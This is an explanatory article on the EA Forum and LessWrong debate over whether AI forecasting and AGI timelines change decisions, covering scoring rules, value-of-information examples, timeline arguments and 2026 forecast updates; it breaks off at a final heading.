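# The EA Forum and LessWrong debate over whether AI forecasting changes decisions

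## What AI forecasting is and when a forecast can change a decision

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Much of the debate about its worth takes place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out how money and careers can do the most good. LessWrong covers reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI, and many people write on both sites. Members have long held forecasting in high regard. They bet on the future for fun and reputation, and charitable funders close to the movement have paid for forecasting websites, tournaments and research. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

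Since 2022, writers on both sites, several of them very good forecasters, have questioned what AI forecasting achieves. One critique is that AI timelines rarely change which action is right. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a very powerful level, such as AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Miles Brundage (2022) made an early version of this argument in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth has made another. Nuño Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasting questions fit poorly with the decisions people face. The bluntest critique is that the funding has not shown results. Marcus Abramovitch (2026), who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, made it in *Forecasting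 is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*.

### Judgmental forecasting and prediction markets

Critics most often have in mind judgmental forecasting, in which people give probabilities on precisely worded questions and an organiser later scores them. This kind of forecasting goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project entered a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The project found that some volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest, and Tetlock called them superforecasters.

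Someone first writes the question together with its resolution criteria, the rules that fix in advance how a judge will decide the answer. Forecasters then usually look for a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. One example in *Forecasting and estimation*, an EA Forum page on technique, is the chance that Joe Biden would be US president on 1 November 2024. A forecaster might start from the share of past presidents who served out their terms, then adjust for what was particular to Biden, such as his age. The organiser usually averages the individual answers, and once the outcome is known, scores them. The common measure is the Brier score:

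Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports f, their expected score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². This is smallest when f equals q, so reporting their true belief gives the best expected score. The score does not measure whether the question mattered to anyone.

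Forecasting tournaments include many questions because a handful is too few to distinguish skill from luck. According to *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an EA Forum post, nearly all tournaments have at least thirty questions, and even elite forecasters struggle to spend ten hours on each. They rely instead on simple models, such as a rule of thumb that defenders have a three- to five-fold military advantage over invaders.

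Metaculus, a website that opened in 2015, collects predictions from the public and rewards accuracy with points. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, puts questions to superforecasters and subject experts and compares their answers. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi get their probabilities from people trading with real money. For example, if a contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 63 cents implies a probability of about 63%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

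In 2023 someone asked on the EA Forum, "Why is EA so enthusiastic about forecasting?" They wanted to know why, if Tetlock's method was so useful, so few people outside the movement used it and there was so little demand for forecasting consultancies. One commenter defended the method on the strength of Tetlock's research, saying that the best forecasters had outperformed even top intelligence experts and could improve because their questions resolved soon enough for them to learn from the results. The same commenter did not expect the skill to carry over to questions like whether AGI will kill everyone in eighty years. Another commenter said that EA overrates the method by a lot. Governments also use horizon scanning, scenario planning and other tools, which practitioners developed over decades to suit decision makers, and this commenter argued that EA prefers Tetlock's technique because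 its accuracy is the easiest to measure.

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had classified information has not held up well. The forecaster Eli Lifland, commenting on Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), cited a review by the research group Arb as having debunked it. Another commenter, Grayden, had read the 2023 thread and concluded that nobody on it could explain the enthusiasm.

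### Timelines models and scenarios

Tereick announced that forecasting had become an official focus area at Open Philanthropy, and Grayden asked for a robust case that it was a good use of charitable money. One reader offered a passage by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, but it was about a timelines model, which is rather different. Its builders estimate how much computation it would take to train a system as large as a human brain on very hard tasks or, at the extreme, to repeat all the computation that animal brains have done over the course of evolution. They then project when that much computation will become affordable, which gives a range of dates for very powerful AI. The inputs depend on judgement, but the work is a long research report by a few people and doesn't involve a crowd vote.

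Scenarios resemble tournaments even less. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. It lays out a timeline of how AI might overtake human researchers and how governments and companies might respond. In its entry for June 2027, most of the human staff at a fictional AI company can no longer contribute usefully. Readers can later check individual claims like this, but much of the interest is in how one event leads to the next.

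People on the two sites use "forecasting" for all of this, so they have often argued about different things without realizing it. Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, recorded a podcast with Lifland in 2024 and listed the word's unclear boundaries among the reasons people disagree about forecasting's importance. Lifland had used a narrow definition under Tereick's announcement, counting as forecasting only questions that many people answer after a little time on each, without much incentive to explain themselves. He thought most of the funder's grants for forecasting in this sense were much less valuable than its AI safety grants. A week earlier in the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had defended forecasting partly by pointing to timelines research. He guessed that this research had shifted more charitable money in recent years than any other single research effort,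 which could be true even if Lifland was right about the grants.

The same thing happened two years later. Under the LessWrong copy of Abramovitch's post, a commenter asked whether he meant only Tetlock's kind of forecasting or also work like *AI 2027*. The commenter broadly agreed with him about Tetlock's kind but was much more excited about work like *AI 2027*. Abramovitch answered that he mostly meant Tetlock's kind but would include *AI 2027* too, since he expected its aggressive predictions to fail and embarrass people who work on AI safety. On the EA Forum, FRI's chief executive defended forecasting by citing both the institute's own studies and the influence of *AI 2027* and of timelines on career advice. Another professional forecaster asked Abramovitch why *AI 2027* did not count as a success.

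If *AI 2027* changed what people did, it counts as a success for forecasting, but mainly for long scenarios. A funder deciding whether to pay for another tournament learns little from it, because writing it did not require a crowd's average forecast. Tournaments and scenarios are still somewhat connected. Lifland had built a reputation in judgmental forecasting before he worked on *AI 2027*, and a tournament that finds people whose longer work is worth reading is useful even if nobody acts on its numbers.

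### When a forecast changes a decision

A forecast is decision-relevant if some plausible value of it would change which option someone should choose or how much they should spend on it. The usual measure of this is the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. The EA Forum's entry on *Value of information* splits this into how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the changed decision would be.

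Suppose a donor can pay for only one of two projects. Project S is an emergency plan worth 10 if AGI comes within ten years and 2 if not. Project L trains young researchers and takes longer to produce results, so it is worth 4 if AGI comes within ten years and 8 if not. If p is the probability of AGI within ten years, S has an expected value of 10p + 2(1 − p), and L has 4p + 8(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 50%.

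| Probability of AGI within ten years | Expected value of S | Expected value of L | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.2 | 6.4 | L |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | Either |
| 60% | 6.8 | 5.6 | S |
| 70% | 7.6 | 5.2 | S |

The donor starts at 60% and so would fund S. If a new forecast moves the donor to 70%, S looks better than before, but the donor would have funded it anyway, so even an excellent forecast has not changed the decision. If the forecast moves the donor to 40%, the donor switches to L, which is worth 6.4, while S would now be worth 5.2, so the gain is 1.2.

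Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that the change in expected value from before to after learning is a misleading measure of the information's value. In the example, the donor's expected value falls from 6.8 with S to 6.4 with L. The donor is still better off for knowing, because otherwise they would have funded S, which would have been worth only 5.2.

Suppose that, before paying for a forecast, the donor sees a two-thirds chance that it will be 70% and a one-third chance that it will be 40%, which average to the donor's current estimate of 60%. Only the lower forecast would change the choice, so the forecast is worth one-third of 1.2, or 0.4, and the donor should not pay more than that. Perfect foresight would let the donor fund S whenever AGI was coming within ten years and L whenever it was not, raising the expected value from 6.8 to 9.2. No forecast of this event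 can be worth more to this donor than the difference, 2.4. If every plausible forecast were above 50%, even a very accurate one would be worth nothing.

That last result depends on the choice being all or nothing. Now let the donor split the money in any proportion, and suppose that returns diminish, so that a project with a share x of the budget produces √x times the value it would have produced with all of it. The best split gives the two projects money in proportion to the squares of their expected values. At a probability of 60%, S should get about 60% of the budget. At 70% it should get about 68%, and at 40% about 40%. The threshold has gone, and every change in the forecast moves some money. (Diminishing returns are essential here. If the last pound did as much good as the first, the donor would put everything into the better project and the jump at 50% would come back.)

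Small changes in the probability bring small gains, though. When it goes from 60% to 70%, adjusting the split adds only about 0.04 to the expected value, while a move from 60% to 40% adds about 0.16. A large funder can therefore nearly always use a better timelines estimate, but the gain from a small adjustment may well not justify the estimate's cost. Someone replying to an earlier sceptical EA Forum post, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, had a large change in mind. They thought forecasts were worth a great deal to the Future Fund, a charitable fund then offering prizes for them, because a very high estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe might lead it to spend almost exclusively on AI.

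Someone choosing between two jobs usually cannot split their time between them, so a forecast changes their decision only if it crosses the probability at which they would switch. That probability differs from person to person, so a shift from 60% to 70% that does not affect most people's choices could still change a few hundred careers in a large enough group.

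## Do AI timelines change what people should do?

When Brundage published his post in 2022, he worked on AI policy at OpenAI and had done some timelines research himself. He considered the subject far more valuable than a random research topic, but he expected further work to help less than people hoped, partly because the earlier work had succeeded. Surveys already showed that AI researchers considered AGI this century plausible, a co-author of the field's leading textbook had written a book that took it seriously, and government reports had mentioned it without dismissing it. Brundage doubted that slightly better evidence of the same kind would persuade anyone who remained unconvinced.

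He also thought that most good actions make sense on any reasonable timeline. AI companies needed better ways to assess risk, governments needed competent staff and serious regulation, and somebody had to do basic safety research. He agreed that the difference between one year and a hundred would matter, but thought people rarely have to choose between timelines that far apart.

He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but the forecast did not help them prepare very much, because people still had to examine each system as it arrived and some of the risks were impossible to foresee. This is fairly good evidence about people already working on AI policy, since they had the right forecast and believed it. It is weaker evidence about someone deciding whether to enter the field or what to fund.

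Brundage said that to change his mind, he would want several historical cases in which people had sensibly changed their plans because of timelines work, and in which the evidence he had listed could not have justified the change. He also wanted realistic examples of two reasonable timelines that led to substantially different policies.

The researcher Carl Shulman offered a counterexample: projects that could use up nearly all of EA donors' money, such as funding a preferred AI company at the frontier. The cost-benefit calculation for such a project depends directly on the probability of AGI in a given period. If the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, so does the chance that the project's result will be used, and it is worth paying twice as much for it. Brundage was sceptical at first but later said that if he rewrote the post, he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample.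 He added that funding an AI company might also make sense on longer timelines, because it could shape norms and public attitudes.

### How close AGI has to be

*AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (John Wentworth, 2022) argues that if AGI is more than about 18 months away, its exact timing hardly matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth estimated that it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given time. If AGI is further off than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether it is ten years away or a hundred. Wentworth put the threshold for recruitment and mentoring at about five years, because training people takes longer. A brilliant beginner may need three to five years of study before making important progress, while an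 experienced person can start now but may have little room to improve.

These thresholds are the lead times of the slower options. A commenter called sudo asked what would follow if deploying an alignment idea took five years instead of 18 months. Wentworth replied that he would then care a little about the difference between timelines of 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. His conclusion holds only if few worthwhile projects take much longer than five years.

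Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed Wentworth to Shulman's examples. Wentworth responded to the most dramatic one, buying up the supply of AI chips or the companies that make them. He thought chip makers would raise prices within months and increase production within about two years, and that new firms would replace the purchased ones in about five. Buying the companies would start to look like a good idea only if AGI was about five years away. He may be right about chips, but he did not discuss political spending or protective equipment against pandemics, which Shulman had also mentioned.

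Daniel Paleka objected that timelines affect which AI designs are worth studying. If AGI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones, which use a design called the transformer. If it takes 10 to 30 years, they may not, and much of the work on how transformers function internally could turn out useless. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a lot but said people should study that question directly, since the design influences the date and not the other way round. Adam Jermyn gave a case where the date does influence the design. If humanity lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, AGI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to invent designs that nobody can build today. Wentworth had already said he would probably accept a narrower claim, that the time the current design needs to reach AGI helps determine whether another design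 overtakes it. A researcher choosing between designs can therefore learn something from a timeline, though probably less than from studying the designs.

### The discount on slow projects

A commenter on Brundage's post pointed out that a technology needing 30 years to take effect is less than half as important if the median AGI timeline is 20 years. This is true if the technology is useless once AGI exists, because AGI will more likely than not arrive within those 30 years. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, the probability that a project taking t years finishes first is 2^(−t/m), where m is the median in years.

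| Median time to AGI | 3-year project finishes first | 10-year project | 30-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 66% | 25% | 2% |
| 10 years | 81% | 50% | 13% |
| 20 years | 90% | 71% | 35% |
| 40 years | 95% | 84% | 59% |

Moving the median AI timeline from 20 years to 40 makes the 30-year technology about 1.7 times as valuable and barely changes the value of the 3-year project. Suppose a donor can fund either a 3-year project or a 10-year project that would do twice as much good if it finished in time. The slower project is better whenever the median is more than seven years. A donor whose median drops from 40 years to 20, or from 20 to 10, should therefore still fund the slower project, as Brundage and Wentworth would expect. If the slower project takes 30 years instead of 10, it is better only when the median is more than 27 years, so the donor should choose it at a median of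 40 but not at 20.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt claimed that it made little difference whether someone's median was 6 years or 15. He thought strategy should change in response to a large rise in the chance of very short timelines, for instance from 20% to 50% that AI will be doing all of AI research and development within three years. But a donor choosing between a 3-year project and a 10-year project should switch to the shorter one at some point as their median falls from 15 years to 6. The two kinds of change are also hard to separate, because with a constant yearly chance, a 15-year median implies a 13% chance within three years and a 6-year median implies 29%. Anyone whose median falls that far has therefore usually become much more worried about the next three years too. Greenblatt allowed that fairly precise views help some people who are already setting priorities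 within AI safety, though he called this niche.

One LessWrong writer rejected this position. Funders had told the writer several times that they would not support reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to produce more intelligent people, because AGI was coming too soon for it to matter. The writer suspected that these funders were being incoherent, but argued that if they meant something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, it would matter a lot whether the right figure was 90% or 40%. A project that needs 20 years would have a 10% chance of finishing before AGI in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, so it would be six times as valuable in the second. In a separate dispute, other people in the thread doubted that reprogenetics would help at all.

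### What people have changed because of timelines

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In 2025 she argued that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably a bad one, and recommended interventions that make sense across many timelines, such as a pause. She had watched people give up projects whose impact might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. In her view, they were treating the median date as a deadline. A project that peaks in 2029 may do some good in 2027 and 2028, and will have its full effect if AGI comes later than expected.

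A writer working on an AI guide for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, agreed that nobody should adjust their plans from month to month, but argued that timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people in EA should reconsider what they were doing. The writer thought general movement building, for instance, had become less attractive relative to working directly on AI. The writer still wanted many people to keep building skills and organisations into the 2030s, because this could give them about ten times as much influence, which could make up for the risk of being too late. Elmore accepted that career planning was one of the better reasons to follow timelines. She objected mainly to using them to choose between interventions.

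Even a robust intervention can become more or less attractive relative to the alternatives as timelines change. In a later discussion, someone who favours a pause argued that shorter timelines make researchers less likely to solve alignment in time, which makes a pause look better compared with research. They also leaned towards a pause if timelines are longer, but with less confidence.

Timelines have influenced some people's choices. Habryka made the largest claim, a guess about charitable money posted under Tereick's announcement, but he gave no figures. In the same discussion, Lifland said his timelines were part of why he preferred forecasting grants closely related to AI. Ivan Vendrov, replying to Wentworth, thought timelines got so much attention because many people use them to decide whether to work on AI safety at all. Executives outside the movement have reacted to a chart of the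 length of tasks that AI can complete, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes chief executives radically changing strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can do.

It is much harder to find evidence that the new decisions were better. Nobody in these discussions compares what people achieved after changing course with what they would have achieved otherwise, and several of the most specific stories are about mistakes. Elmore's are, and so, according to the person who told it, is the one about reprogenetics. The philosopher Toby Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on the largest risks to humanity, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done, and many people working on those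 risks have told him that it inspired them. He later put off writing another book for the same reason and has come to think he gave the argument too much weight. (Critics of timelines naturally collect bad examples, so these cases don't show that most changes were for the worse.)

The move towards AI work after 2022 looks better in hindsight, given how fast AI has improved. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many people would have reconsidered their careers after using it even if nobody had published a timeline. So the move does not clearly meet Brundage's first condition, that earlier evidence could not have justified the change.

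### Planning for a wide range of dates

In a 2026 essay, Ord argued for planning for what he calls broad timelines. Informed people disagree widely, and most are individually very uncertain. Even Kokotajlo, whom many associate with short timelines, gave a distribution with a peak in 2028, a median of 2030 and a one-in-ten chance of a date beyond 2050. Ord read this as making the next US presidential term the most likely one for such AI to arrive in, but with only a 35% chance, so a government that planned for that term alone would probably be preparing for the wrong one.

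Ord's median estimate for when AI would transform the world was 2038, and he gave about a one-in-five chance of it happening within five years. A book takes roughly five years to have an effect, so he estimated that the risk of being late removes only a fifth of its expected value. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines. He wanted governments to prepare more for early arrival, and people already working on AI risk to do more work that takes years to have an effect, such as founding research fields.

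One commenter accepted the wide distribution of timelines but still thought most people should concentrate on short ones. The commenter argued that fewer people are prepared for an early arrival, that the danger is greater, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. The commenter also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI came late, more than work aimed at long timelines would if AGI came early.

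Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, tests part of this argument. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and estimates how much good a given effort would do in each. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one because the future being saved is better, mainly due to a lower risk that a few people seize extreme power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage that larger cut, but large funders probably could not, since it takes time to find and train enough people to spend the money well. These figures rest on many guesses, and anyone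 using them still has to multiply by the probability of each scenario.

Forethought also gives practical examples of the kind Brundage asked for. Outreach to high-school students is much less valuable if the critical date is 2027 rather than 2035, and so is supporting candidates for junior political offices, who need time to rise. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if the date is 2027. An eight-year gap is well within the range of informed disagreement, so Brundage's second condition seems to be met for people choosing between fast and slow projects.

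### Whether the exception for very short timelines now applies

Wentworth and Greenblatt both said that timelines matter when AGI may be very close. For Wentworth, that meant a non-trivial chance of AGI within about 18 months. Greenblatt thought it was worth arguing hard for very short timelines once the chance of AGI within two years seemed to be more than about 25%.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave estimates well past both thresholds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, less than 14 months away. On Wentworth's reasoning, an alignment researcher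 who believes these estimates should stop looking for better ideas and start implementing the best one available.

Their main reason was a METR study of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study's central estimate is that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The study also found that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

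A second METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates the chart the executives had reacted to. The chart measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In the original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, though the horizons themselves could be off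 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear how far success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to research. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's chart were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those Google observed. Anyone with a 2027 timeline has to explain why a gap that large would close within a year, or why it doesn't matter.

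The forecasters' estimates have also changed a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, although even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by that month. Because they had a model ready, they could work out new dates within days of METR's study, but readers have good reason not to adopt those dates wholesale.

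Someone might put the chance at 50% if these forecasters are right and 5% if they are wrong. If they give the forecasters even odds of being right, their overall estimate is about 28%, just over Greenblatt's threshold. If they give them one chance in four, it is about 16%. Reasonable people's estimates now fall both above and below the threshold, so a better estimate could change more decisions than in 2022, when most forecasters were confident that AGI was more than 18 months away, though it would not change all of them. Lifland and colleagues conclude that pausing or substantially slowing frontier development is now incredibly urgent, and Elmore was already campaigning for a pause in 2025 without relying on a date.

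## Whether forecasting questions fit the decisions about AI

Even someone willing to act on a forecast needs it to be about something their decision depends on. In his 2023 essay, Sempere, who founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued that forecasting questions about AI rarely meet this condition. He contrasted them with the forecasts a person might make before starting a company. That person can look up how often startups succeed, check how their friends' startups have done, and estimate the probability of each step on the path to success. They can then use the resulting estimate to decide whether to start the company, by comparing the money they might make with what they would earn in a job.

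The first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress were rather different. They asked how many papers on language processing researchers would post to a preprint server between 2021 and 2030, what share of US GDP software and information services would contribute at the end of 2030, and how much graphics performance a dollar would buy on various dates. Sempere thought the answers might help people understand the field in general but had little bearing on any decision they were about to make. (The hardware question is perhaps the best of the three, since timelines models need the price of computation as an input.)

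He suggested asking instead whether a particular safety research agenda would succeed, or how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own AI safety grants. He conceded that these might be worse forecasting questions. Anyone can count papers, but people may disagree for years about whether a research agenda has succeeded.

### Vague terms and late answers

Misha Yagudin, who contributed to the essay, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" that forecasters could use. Even the price of computation is hard to define. If Nvidia and Microsoft invest a billion dollars in an AI company, and the company pays them a billion dollars for chips and data centres, it is unclear what the computation cost. Organisers can spend a lot of effort on definitions or accept that forecasters are answering slightly different questions. They can also combine several overlapping questions into an index,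 but this costs more and forecasters may find it dull.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a follow-up on Sempere's website, proposes a "resolution council" to judge questions that have no agreed source for the answer. An organiser could then ask whether a company's safety measures were competent, which is close to what a regulator wants to know. But forecasters would partly be predicting the council's opinions.

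Some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late to act. Rewards also work poorly for such questions. A forecaster has little reason to bet that AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because the winnings would be worth less in that world. A high forecast of a risk can also prompt people to reduce it, which makes the forecast look wrong. Asking for the probability if nobody acts avoids this problem, but the answer can't be scored once people do act.

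### Rare events and the long-range record

Forecasters improve by checking their predictions, which takes decades if the questions are about decades. Sempere also worried that short-term questions teach habits that fail later, such as expecting little to change. He imagined a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. In a quiet year the 2% forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the 0% forecaster gets a perfect 0. The chance of 20 quiet years in a row is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the worse forecaster will probably have the better record for at least that long. The expected scores are the other way round:

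Saying 2%: 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196

Saying 0%: 0.02 × 1² + 0.98 × 0² = 0.0200

Sempere wrote that the people who said 2% would have the poorer record when the catastrophe came. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this is true only until the catastrophe is scored. In that year the 2% forecaster scores 0.9604 and the 0% forecaster scores 1, a difference that offsets the 2% forecaster's penalties from 99 years without a catastrophe. But for decades before that, anyone who chose an adviser by track record would probably have chosen the wrong one.

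A tournament can shorten the wait by asking many such questions at once, but it would need about 800 independent questions before the expected gap between the two forecasters was twice its standard error. There are not that many risks from AI, and they are not independent. A co-founder of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, has similarly argued that superforecasters struggle to accumulate enough resolved questions to learn to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. A track record therefore cannot show whether someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% is right.

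The evidence Sempere cited on long-range accuracy is mixed. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years. But a 2023 paper on slow-moving features of world politics found that experts predicting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. Sempere called this not terrible, though such a score may be easy to achieve if the events are rare. If 7.6% of them happen, someone who answers 7.6% to every question also scores 0.07. Sempere also cited a review of futurists by the writer Dan Luu, who found that people who applied one favourite idea to everything did badly, while the more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and had learned from past mistakes.

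AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. A single miss like this proves little, since one in twenty such events should happen, but nearly all the misses have been underestimates.

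Some longer forecasts did well. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story in which text predictors become chatbots, learn to write notes to themselves and then turn into agents. Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up but most of his political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, which would make a good record of forecasting AI capabilities less useful.

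### Sempere's verdict and his later work

Sempere compared AI forecasting with books, think-tank reports, theoretical models, discussion on LessWrong and deference to famous thinkers, and judged that it "does OK". He thought none of the options was great, and that some, particularly deference to famous thinkers, might be worse than forecasting. He did not conclude that people should give up on forecasting AI.

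He thought the most fundamental problem was that nobody may have thought of the right hypothesis. Bayesian reasoning, in which people adjust the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence arrives, works only if the true hypothesis is among them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied the dangers of AI for years and still failed to predict the rise of large language models. But he thought replacing forecasting with scenario planning could be a mistake, because planners may assume even more about how events will unfold and have no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong.

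Sempere offered three ways forward. One, which he called a Faustian bargain, is to ask short-term and long-term questions, wait for the short-term ones to resolve, and give more weight to whoever did best on them. Todd's results count against using general forecasting records this way, since the people with the best records on geopolitics were among the worst on AI. Records on AI questions may be more useful, and FRI has been trying to identify the best AI forecasters in its expert panel. Another is to write down rival hypotheses about AI and track the evidence for each, which Sempere hoped might let people anticipate developments six months to two years sooner. The most ambitious is to start from the decisions that need better foresight and build new forecasting methods for them.

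Sempere's own later work is closest to that last option. In *Sentinel Funding Memo*, Sempere and Sur (2024) sought money for an organisation that pairs forecasters with an emergency response team. The forecasters watch current events and alert the team when the risk of a global catastrophe seems high enough, so each forecast has a user and an action tied to it. Sentinel says it works on the time-scales that suit judgmental forecasting best. Emergency response has been harder to staff than forecasting, and a more recent page lists potentially finding someone to lead it among Sentinel's bottlenecks. Sempere also ran a consultancy that made estimates for clients' large decisions and describes it as very profitable, so some people pay for forecasts that fit their choices.

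Sempere's view of long-range questions seems to have shifted. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026), he argues that people spend far too long on whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2030, and that the world of 2040 seems much easier to forecast. Forecasters can assume that current technologies will spread, and describe worlds that reality will be "at least as wacky as". He considers such descriptions already useful for action. They set a minimum amount of change, so they are much looser than the forecasts he had criticised and would be hard to give a Brier score.

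### What decision makers lack

In 2026, the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former adviser at the UK Treasury, said that senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, so a precise probability answers a question they never asked. People building AI forecasting tools had also told the director that they kept finding users wanted help identifying the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

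The director thinks numbers are most valuable for exposing disagreement, and that a few points of accuracy matter much less. Two officials can both call an outcome likely without noticing that one means 55% and the other 95%. Once they write the numbers down, they can ask why their estimates differ. Exposing a disagreement doesn't settle it, though, and it then helps to know whose forecasts have been more accurate.

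Better questions may not be enough to make forecasts change decisions. The founder of a company that has run forecasting projects for more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Some of the ignored forecasts were closely tied to decisions, such as those about the clients' own product launches and budget overruns. The founder blames office politics, since acting on a forecast may require a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control.

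Lifland wrote in 2021 that effective altruist organisations seemed willing to use crowd forecasts but could not get good ones on the questions they cared about. He named three bottlenecks: questions that would affect important decisions are hard to write, forecasters have little incentive to spend longer on the important ones, and competition discourages them from helping each other. He had spent several months forecasting every Metaculus question due to resolve within 18 months, because that was how to climb the leaderboard. When he explained his reasoning, other forecasters moved towards his answer and he lost his advantage. In the AI progress tournament, each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters. When the organisers began requiring three comments from each person, most people wrote very brief ones.

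The FutureSearch co-founder thinks the most serious loss is the missing reasoning. Even a simple model lets a reader change an assumption and see how the result changes, which a bare probability does not. The co-founder would rather have facts and models for a few important questions than mediocre probabilities on 700. Sempere likewise found that a report containing predictions was often more useful than the predictions alone. If they are right, the leaderboards reward forecasters for leaving out the reasoning, which readers need most.

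### Conditional questions

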